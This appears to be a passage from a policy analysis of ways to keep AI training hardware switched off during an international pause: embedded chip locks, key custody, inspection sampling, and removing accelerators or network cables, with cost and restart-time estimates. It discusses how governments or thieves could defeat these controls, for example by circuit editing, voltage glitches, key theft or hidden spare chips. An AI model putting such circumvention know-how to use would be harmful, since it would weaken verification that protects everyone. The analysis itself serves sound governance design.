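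False alarms are also expensive when the response is to destroy the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a very low rate could disrupt a large cluster. If each case gave one false alarm every 1,000 years on average, a cluster with 100,000 cases would lose about 100 chips a year. Replacing them at the H100's launch price would cost $3.4 million, which the owner of such a large cluster could afford. A power surge or other fault that set off many cases at once would be much worse.

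### Quick to switch on, slow to switch off

With either design, a host that has the authority's permission can switch its chips on as soon as the licences arrive. Petrie's design requires many more signatures than a firmware lock, because each block needs its own signed licence. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need a billion licences. If each computer signed 20,000 licences a second, one computer would take about 14 hours and 100 computers would take about eight minutes.

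The nonces would come to 160 kilobytes per chip, or 16 gigabytes for the cluster. Petrie gives about 10 kilobytes per chip, which again fits 1,000 blocks better than 10,000. Someone could carry that much data on a portable drive if the site had no internet connection, but the owner of a secret data centre may worry that other data could leave on the drive.

As with firmware licences, switching the chips off takes longer because existing allowances have to run out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken communications link doesn't stop legitimate work. If a cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips had three days of allowance left when its owner broke an agreement, it could perform about 10^25 operations before stopping, which is ten times the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

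Because the allowance counts operations, an idle chip keeps its unused allowance for as long as it has power. Cutting the power would reset every block to zero immediately, but the host controls the power supply. This matters for chips that run under licence until a crisis, but not for chips that an agreement keeps off from the beginning, because they have no allowance to use up.

Shorter licences would reduce the delay but cause more interruptions. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. The training stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. With Petrie's blocks, any chip that lost power during a repair would need new licences before it could rejoin the cluster. The 2024 FlexHEG proposal suggested renewing licences every three months, which would let an owner ignore the authority for most of that time.

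### Thieves and governments

A thief with a few stolen chips would find either lock very hard to defeat. Petrie plans mainly for a richer opponent, a secret project with $1 billion and its own hardware experts that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The project's most direct method would be to edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale. Common versions of this machine can't resolve the smallest features on the most advanced chips. Petrie would also put each lock's transistors beside the ones that do the chip's work, so that a mistake in editing the lock would ruin both.

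Using many locks helps because each edit the attacker makes is another chance to ruin the chip. Suppose an attacker must edit 5,000 blocks and each edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the chip. The chance that the chip survives is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%, so the attacker would destroy roughly 150 chips for each one unlocked. If the risk per edit fell to 1 in 10,000, about 61% of the chips would survive, so a tenfold improvement in technique would remove most of the protection. O'Gara and colleagues note that the tools for making these edits are becoming cheaper and more capable.

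Thousands of locks give much less protection against an attack that affects all of them at once. A brief dip in the supply voltage can make a circuit skip a step, and every block shares the same supply. Petrie proposes having the blocks check their licences at random moments and adding circuits that detect such dips. A design error would also appear in every copy. An attacker might find a way to run useful work through parts of the chip that no block controls.

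Ansari adds that a skilled non-state group could measure a block's power use to attack its cryptography. This is a weaker objection to Petrie's main design than Ansari's concern about voltage attacks, because attackers normally use such measurements to recover a secret key, and the block doesn't have one.

FlexHEG is better at exposing a government that cheats in secret, because an inspector can see a broken case from outside but would have to open the chip to see an edited circuit. A tamper-evident case would not need to destroy anything, and Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to make one within one to three years. A government might instead intercept accelerators before anyone fits the case. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing each accelerator cryptographically with its guard processor, so that the accelerator won't work alone.

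Governments could also plant a weakness during design or manufacture. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that helps design a case and makes it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Ansari considers this a more serious threat than editing chips one at a time, since a single hidden flaw would affect a whole production run.

Nobody has shown that either design would hold against a government that openly breaks an agreement. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best sealed cases. By 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could, although they could not estimate the cost per device. They think such a government might assign thousands of experts to the problem. Ansari argues that editing thousands of chips individually would be too expensive to be plausible, even for a state. A government that believed its security was at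 stake might still accept the expense.

The extra time could still be valuable. As an illustration, if each edit took one minute, 5,000 edits would take 83 hours per chip. With 100 machines running day and night, a state would need more than 11 months to unlock 10,000 chips, even if it ruined none of them. Unlocking the same number of chips with a firmware lock might take weeks.

### Who holds the signing keys

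Someone who stole the authority's private key could open every block on a chip, however many there are, and an inspector would find no trace of the theft on the chip.

Losing the private key would be as serious as having it stolen. The matching public key is fixed in the circuits, so if every copy of the private key were destroyed, nobody could license the chips again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in specially protected devices in several places. Each backup makes loss less likely but gives thieves another copy to steal.

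Requiring several keyholders to sign makes theft harder. In a "k of n" scheme, a licence is valid only if at least k of the n keyholders have signed it. Then k keyholders would have to be dishonest to release the chips without authority, and n − k + 1 would have to refuse to sign to block their release.

| Signatures required | Keyholders needed to release the chips improperly | Keyholders needed to keep the chips off |
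|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The scheme protects equally well against improper release and blocked release only if about half the keyholders must sign. If the only keyholders are two rival governments, either each can release the chips alone or each has a veto. If an agreement lapsed, the government that was ahead in AI would have a reason to use its veto.

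The parties could not solve this by signing licences in advance and leaving them with a neutral bank, because the chips generate new nonces every time they start, so nobody can know beforehand what to sign. The blocks with counters would allow advance signing, since their nonces are predictable, but anyone who got into the bank could then switch on the chips.

Petrie and colleagues suggested another safeguard for FlexHEG. Every chip would permanently accept one basic set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size, so that the owner could always fall back on it if the keyholders became unreasonable. But if those rules had a flaw, nobody could force owners to install a correction.

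Ansari rates shared control over training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four grades, because no prototype exists and no one has settled what happens when a signatory fails to respond. Shared control over simple on-off licences should be easier, since the signatories do not have to understand the computing job. Checking several signatures is routine, and Petrie and Aarne set out the procedure in about 30 lines of code. Choosing the signatories and writing rules for what happens when one refuses to sign would be harder.

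Giving each batch of chips its own key would limit the damage from one theft. If a million chips were divided into 100 batches, a stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them, about a tenth of a frontier training cluster. This helps only if different people guard the keys, because an employee with access to all 100 could copy them as easily as one.

### Looking inside a sample of chips

A foreign government would first want to examine the design to confirm that every useful path through the chip includes several blocks, and that the blocks contain no secret way to open them or to sabotage the owner's work. Because Petrie's blocks are scattered through the chip, the government's engineers would need to see much of the manufacturer's most valuable circuitry. FlexHEG's guard processor is separate and could have a public design, so outsiders could study it without seeing the accelerator's design. Petrie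 and Aarne also suggest using three guard processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when their outputs differ.

The government would then need evidence that the real chips match the approved design. Petrie proposes that inspectors take apart a random sample of chips and compare images of their circuits with the design. A short calculation gives the number of chips they need to inspect.

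Suppose a fraction p of the chips has been altered. A randomly chosen chip is unaltered with probability 1 − p. If the stock is large, the chance that all n chips in a sample are unaltered is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, the same 95% chance as for existing chips. The inspection would destroy 300 chips, worth about $10 million at the H100's launch price.

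In a stock of one million chips, 1% is 10,000 altered chips. In a stock of ten million, the same 10,000 would be only 0.1%, and a sample of 300 would find one 26% of the time. Inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips to get back to a 95% chance of finding one. They have to decide how many altered chips would be dangerous before they can choose a sample size.

The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they examine it. If they noticed the change only half the time, the 95% would fall to 78%. O'Gara and colleagues point out that as chips grow more complex, attackers have more trouble finding a security feature, but defenders also have more trouble finding a hidden change. A flaw planted at the factory is in every chip, so inspectors would need to examine only one, but they would have to notice the flaw among 80 billion transistors.

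The host must not influence which chips the inspectors take. It could keep altered chips out of the sample by reporting them as lost or broken, so inspectors would have to treat missing chips as suspect.

Once inspectors trust the chips, checking that the chips stay off takes little work. A government that must sign every licence knows from its own records that nobody has legitimately switched them on.

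### When an algorithm fails

The permanent key makes Petrie's blocks hard to tamper with, but it also makes their cryptography impossible to update. The main design uses a common elliptic-curve signature method. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it, so Petrie wants some blocks to use newer methods that should resist quantum attacks.

The newer methods carry risks too. Researchers at Leiden and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica helped build HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had reached the third round of a NIST competition to choose new standards. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a researcher working with the company's Claude Mythos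 Preview model had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size.

Halving the key size of a scheme with 128-bit security would cut the number of steps needed to break it from about 3.4 × 10^38 to about 1.8 × 10^19. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to develop, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

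No working product relied on HAWK, so withdrawing it was simple. If a manufacturer had already built HAWK into a million AI chips as their only lock, the only fix would have been to replace the chips, which would have cost about $34 billion at the H100's launch price. Until they were replaced, anyone who could carry out the attack could have forged licences.

The attack does not affect the elliptic-curve method in Petrie's main design, which uses different mathematics. But a chip that a company began designing in 2027 might still be in use in the mid-2030s, and until then its cryptography would have to withstand attacks by AI systems that keep improving.

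Petrie's main protection is to vary the methods the blocks use. If the 10,000 blocks were split evenly among four methods and one method failed, the other 7,500 blocks would still keep the chip off. Some blocks could use AES-256, a cipher in which the block and the authority share a secret key. Anthropic's researchers also found a faster attack on AES, but only on weakened versions that leave out some of its steps. The AES-256 blocks do contain a secret, so Petrie would give each one a different key.

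Other blocks could work without cryptography. In one version, the block and the authority share 10,000 secret random bits. For each licence, the block requests 50 of them, chosen at random, and opens if the answer is right. Each answer reveals more of the secret to the owner. Five years of monthly licences, plus some restarts, would take about 100 licences, after which the owner might know half of the secret.

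Petrie estimates that the owner would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits. That means 2^25 possibilities, or about a year at one guess a second. This overstates the block's security if it asks a new question after each wrong guess, because some questions will include more of the bits the owner knows. The owner would then answer each bit correctly with probability 0.75, and all 50 with probability 0.75^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million. With a one-second delay for the question and another for the answer, success would take about six weeks on average. After the block's first year, when only a tenth of the secret has been revealed, the same attack would take hundreds of thousands of years.

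FlexHEG handles a broken algorithm more easily, because the keyholders can update the software on its guard processor. They would have to act before anyone exploited the break, since an attacker who could forge signatures could also send false updates.

### Years before most chips have the lock

Ansari's review, published in April 2026, rates both embedded off-switches and FlexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable". Ansari based the ratings on the published literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The FlexHEG rating may be slightly too low, since developers have built a partial prototype that measures a chip's power use, though it falls well short of the security the design requires.

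Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these locks, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A company that began in January 2027 would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to redesign the chips and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become obsolete at the frontier, for a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

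Both estimates depend on companies still buying new chips quickly. An agreement that slowed chip production would also slow the replacement of unlocked chips, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that their figure would rise if growth in computing power slowed. Ansari adds that the United States and its allies can insist on such locks only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. If China learned to make comparable chips, it could leave the locks out.

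Older chips keep working after they stop being competitive. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, enough for 160 clusters of 100,000 each. None of these chips has a lock in its circuits, and nobody can add one now.

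## Removing parts from a large AI training cluster

Nobody can add a lock to the circuits of a finished chip, so a halt that began soon would need another way to keep existing hardware switched off. A government could remove the accelerators from their machines, or the cables that join them, and store the parts elsewhere. This needs no new technology, but the published plans for halting AI development contain little about it.

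### What the plans would do with existing chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives each state 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared building. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to larger sites. Each state would also give the agreement's technical body a register of its chips, including their serial numbers and network connections, and update it every 90 days.

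Most of these chips would keep running existing AI models. If inspectors could not tell what some of them were doing, the owner would have to power those chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Governments could buy chips or let the owners keep them in a monitored building. Governments could also buy broken chips cheaply to prevent anyone from repairing them in secret. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify that the owner has destroyed it.

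The draft agreement covers removal mainly for states that want to leave. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to send its clusters and chip-making equipment to a place the agreement's governing council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, citing North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention, but do not adopt, putting important AI hardware in third countries from the start, where others could confiscate it if a party withdrew.

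*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 tools, from tracking chip shipments to shutting down chip factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" made up of computing caps, licences, chip registries, and controls on exports and production. Neither plan includes taking a working machine apart and storing its parts separately, as de-alerting does with missiles and their warheads.

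Two proposals come closer to removing parts from a cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an owner could unplug its AI servers and prove that the chips were idle by leaving them "stacked on a table instead of in server racks". *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes replacing the high-speed cables between racks with much slower ones. These proposals involve the accelerators and the network, the two parts a government could most easily remove.

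### Taking out the accelerators or the network

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators might have 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each. In many such servers, all eight sit on one large board that technicians can remove in one piece. Without these boards, the cluster cannot train AI models or run them at any useful speed.

If technicians remove only the network cables and switches, each server still has eight working accelerators joined by short links inside the box. At the rate used earlier for an H100, one server would need almost ten years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. The owner could still use all 12,500 servers to answer customers' questions with existing models.

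This works because training and ordinary use put very different loads on the network. During training, many copies of a model work through different data and then exchange corrections, called gradients, so that they all learn the same thing. Copies that only answer questions don't need to communicate with one another. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each copy would have to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of gradients per training step, or more than 100 gigabytes a second if a step takes about ten seconds. A machine with 72 accelerators answering questions would need only about 1.4 megabytes a second.

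Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on two servers with two older accelerators each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes. Generating images came closest to their proposed cap of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at 700 kilobytes.

They then tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers work alone for hundreds of steps before comparing results. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. A link capped at 1 megabyte a second would take 28 hours to carry this, but the replacement cables in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, at 100 megabytes a second, would take 17 minutes. The test used a small model on four accelerators, so the transfers would take longer for a frontier model. Even so, the speed of the remaining connection matters as much as removing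 the fast cables.

Both sources also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving scores, may need much less communication than ordinary training. Removing the network would therefore make it much harder to train a new model from scratch but might not stop an owner from improving an existing one, whereas removing the accelerators would stop both.

Removing the network would also end some civilian uses. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for DeepSeek-R1, which takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. To run it, the owner would have to compress the model or leave small groups of servers connected. Larger groups could run larger models for customers, but would also let the owner do more training within each group.

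### Refitting 12,500 servers

The time needed to put the parts back is:

(servers × hours per server ÷ teams working) + transport + testing

If each server takes half an hour and 100 teams work at once, fitting the parts in 12,500 servers takes 62.5 hours (12,500 × 0.5 ÷ 100). That is about eight working days of eight hours, or 2.6 days if the teams work around the clock. With two technicians in each team and three shifts a day, the faster schedule needs 600 people.

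The half-hour figure is an assumption. Technicians may have to drain and reconnect liquid cooling, clean contacts or replace damaged seals, and some buildings don't have room for 100 teams.

| Hours per server | Teams at work | Working hours | Days around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 62.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 250 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 25 | 1,000 | 41.7 |

Reconnecting the network would probably take about as long. If a team needed 15 minutes to reattach one server's cables, 100 teams would finish in about 31 hours. They would also have to reinstall the switches and find any wrongly connected cables.

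The state could start computing before it had refitted every server. After 24 hours, 100 teams working at half an hour per server would have refitted 4,800 servers with 38,400 accelerators. Running together, these could pass 10^24 operations in about 18 hours. Negotiators who based an agreement on the full refitting time would therefore overestimate how long the other parties had to react.

The fastest published construction of a large cluster gives a rough check on these figures. In October 2024 Nvidia said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had built its 100,000-accelerator Colossus cluster in Memphis, including the building work, in 122 days. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The 19-day figure comes from the supplier, and the whole cluster may not have been running when training began. xAI was also installing complete racks, whereas a refitting team would already have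 the racks, power supply and cooling in place. Still, the example suggests that a well-prepared owner could refit such a cluster in weeks, not months.

Testing the cluster could take longer than refitting its parts. If interruptions were as frequent per chip as in Meta's Llama 3 training, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about once every 27 minutes. A cluster whose chips had all just been moved would probably stop more often at first. A state in a hurry could start training anyway and repair servers as they failed.

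### Next door, abroad or bought again

Where the parts are stored affects the total time far more than how fast the technicians work. The following estimates assume 2.6 days for fitting the parts and a week for testing. For parts stored abroad, they add a week of travel and the 14 days' notice that Scher and colleagues' draft requires before anyone moves AI chips. They also assume a half-year wait for new accelerators.

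| Source of the accelerators | Days to get them | Fitting and testing | Total | What takes longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A store next door | 1 | 9.6 | About 11 days | Testing |
| A store abroad that agrees to return them | 21 | 9.6 | About a month | Notice and transport |
| New ones, after the store abroad refuses | 180 | 9.6 | Just over six months | Waiting for delivery |
| Hidden spares nearby | 1 | 9.6 | About 11 days | Testing |

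If the parts are stored next door, the time needed to restart the cluster depends mostly on how quickly technicians can refit them. In the slowest case in the earlier table, fitting alone would take six weeks, but the host can shorten this by training more teams. Iran, which had stored its centrifuges on site, began refitting some within three weeks.

Storing the parts abroad adds little delay if the custodian has to return them on request. It matters most when a host breaks the agreement, because the custodian can then refuse to return them. The host would have to seize the parts, which might mean attacking another country, or replace 100,000 accelerators. The replacements would cost $3.4 billion at the H100's launch price.

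*AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, written before a US–Chinese summit planned for September 2026, suggests designing a pause around breakout time, following the one-year aim behind the Iran deal. None of the totals in the table reaches a year. To reach it, the parties would need to store the accelerators outside the host's control and also restrict the supply of new ones. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

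Removal could begin without waiting for chip designers. If all 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 were in eight-chip servers, there would be two million servers to empty. If each server took half an hour, 1,000 teams would need 1,000 working hours, or 125 eight-hour days. That is close to the 120 days in the draft agreement, but packing and transport would add time, and finding the chips might take longer than removing them.

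### Nothing to unlock, but something to replace

A locked accelerator contains everything it needs to work, so an engineer who finds a flaw in the lock can use the chip. If the accelerators have been moved to another country, expertise in chip security does not help the host, because the empty servers leave no code to guess or circuit to edit. The host would need the original accelerators or others that fit.

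The host may already have replacement parts. Data-centre operators keep spares for repairs, and by Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers had taken enough chips into China by the end of 2025 to refill the example cluster six times, if the chips were the right type. A state with two million accelerators could keep 100,000 in reserve by hiding only 5% of them.

Spares are especially useful to a host that still has an empty cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. A secret data centre of that size would need a large building, a heavy power supply and extensive cooling, all of which might be visible to satellites. The declared site still has all of these after removal, so the host only has to bring in the chips.

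An agreement could make this harder by also removing other parts, such as the power equipment, or by dismantling the racks. Each addition would make refitting take longer for an honest owner too. Another option is to remove accelerators that fit only one model of server. If the host's spares were a different model, technicians might have to replace the whole server, not just its board.

The network parts would be easier to replace. Ordinary data centres also use fast cables and switches, and more companies make these parts than make leading accelerators. The draft agreement's register would record the connections within each cluster, but its rules on production and sales concentrate on chips. Parties that relied on removing the network would have to track cables and switches as carefully as chips, and cables and switches are cheaper and easier to hide.

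If every chip has a lock, hidden spares are less of a problem for code locks than for removing parts, because a spare still needs a licence. But a chip hidden before locks were installed would have no lock. For existing hardware, both methods therefore depend on finding nearly all the chips.

### Truckloads and passwords

A disloyal employee could steal the signing key for Petrie's embedded locks by writing it on a slip of paper.

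Stealing the accelerators themselves would take a lot of transport and labour. If each packed board takes up a quarter of a pallet and a lorry carries 25 pallets, the example cluster would fill 125 lorries. Even a tenth of it, 10,000 accelerators, would need 13 lorries, along with loaders, drivers and guards willing to ignore the theft. Someone at the store would probably notice the missing crates the next day.

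The difference is largest for an insider acting against the host government's wishes. If the government itself sends the lorries, its guards and drivers are following orders, as Iran's technicians were when they reinstalled the centrifuges. Foreign guards or a foreign storage site would then protect better than requiring several local officials to approve a release.

Removing boards and packing them in crates also makes them easier for ordinary thieves to steal. A board with eight H100s would have cost $272,000 at launch, so a van with ten boards would carry more than $2.7 million worth of chips. Boards sold to many different buyers would contribute little to a secret training project, but a government could become one of the buyers.

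The custodian is another possible insider. It could refuse to return the parts after the agreement lapsed, damage them, or secretly add something to them. The owner would want its own seals on the crates and the right to inspect them. But opening a crate to look for damage is simpler than checking that a foreign program contains no hidden way to disable a chip.

### What inspectors could count

Inspectors checking the example cluster would look for 12,500 empty spaces in the servers and 12,500 boards in storage. They could do this without reading firmware or trusting the chip designer. They would not need access to the owner's AI models or data, which should make the inspection easier for a government to accept.

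Inspectors would have to confirm that the boards in the crates were real, because a host could store broken accelerators or convincing copies and keep the working ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that basic serial numbers are not secure against a determined cheat. Inspectors could instead choose boards at random and run them in their own test server. The sampling formula used for embedded locks also applies here, but these tests need not destroy the chip. Inspectors could then seal the crates and watch the storage site's doors.

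Continuous monitoring at the gates has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty allowed inspectors outside former missile factories to weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes to X-ray them. An accelerator board is much smaller than a missile, so inspectors at a data centre would have to search ordinary vans as well.

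Electricity use provides another check. A cluster without its accelerators should draw only a small part of its normal 130 megawatts, and a return to full power would be hard to hide from an inspector with access to the meters. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to use for coarse detection, but notes that no published study measures how often it gives false alarms. An alarm might also come late, since the host could install most of the boards before turning on the power.

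If technicians have removed only the network, inspectors can learn very little from power use, because the accelerators may be running existing models at full load. Inspectors would have to watch the connections between thousands of servers and look for new cables or wireless links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software could measure the traffic, but they say an owner could easily falsify the results because the software runs on the owner's machines. Cameras and locked cable ducts would be harder to defeat, but inspectors would need to install them throughout the building.

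Inspectors can't learn from either arrangement what hardware exists elsewhere. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says that chips could be hidden at a declared data centre among other machines in a server room, in an area that supposedly has no chips, or in a secret room. Staff might also move them from one area to another during the inspection. Chips in a separate warehouse would be even harder to find.

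Scher and colleagues expect investigators to find clusters of 100,000 accelerators easily, and probably clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 could be quite difficult to find. But several of their methods detect electricity use or heat. Unplugged spares use no electricity and give off no heat, so a warehouse with 125 lorryloads of crates would look much like any other warehouse.

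Sales records are more promising. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes making the leading chip producers hand over detailed records and comparing them with the chips each side declares. If a country had bought 2.1 million accelerators and could show inspectors only two million, it would have to account for the other 100,000. The comparison is weaker for smuggled chips. It is also weaker for chips made by a company the host controls, because the host could alter that company's records. Scher and colleagues also propose using whistleblowers, investigations of smuggling networks and interviews with data-centre staff.

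Inspectors can therefore be fairly confident that a declared cluster is empty, but much less confident that the host cannot refill it. By contrast, it is hard to prove that a lock has no secret bypass, but locked spares add nothing to the host's capacity while the lock holds.

### Damage, idle chips and the end of a pause

Moving 100,000 accelerators would break some of them. If 1% failed after removal and refitting, replacing the 1,000 broken chips would cost $34 million at the H100's launch price. With a 1% chance of failure for each chip, the chance that all eight in a server still work is 0.99^8, or about 92%, so technicians would have to repair nearly 1,000 of the 12,500 servers.

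Losing the use of the chips would cost much more. Newer models replace accelerators within a few years, so a chip loses much of its value while in storage. If the example cluster's chips lost their $3.4 billion value evenly over four years, each year in storage would cost $850 million, not counting the empty building or the services that customers could no longer use. Hospitals, researchers and businesses that had rented the chips would need compensation or other computers.

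This is the main reason Scher and colleagues prefer to keep chips running under supervision. Removing only the network is a possible compromise, because customers could keep using most of the servers. But inspectors would then have to watch a running data centre instead of an empty one.

A slow restart would also delay a state that had kept its promises. If one side secretly began training with hidden spares while the other had stored all its accelerators abroad, the honest side would need about a month to get its own cluster running again, by the estimates above. Gan includes restart time when calculating how long a pause can remain stable. If each side could see the other preparing to refit, both might race to finish, as nuclear powers might race to put warheads back on their missiles.

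When the pause ended, the stored accelerators would all return to use at once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing power left unused during an agreement could lead to very fast AI progress afterwards. Stored accelerators would add to this risk if researchers had kept finding more efficient training methods during the pause. The parties could instead return the accelerators in stages. At 10,000 a month, for instance, the example cluster would take ten months to refill, and the custodian could stop deliveries if something went wrong.
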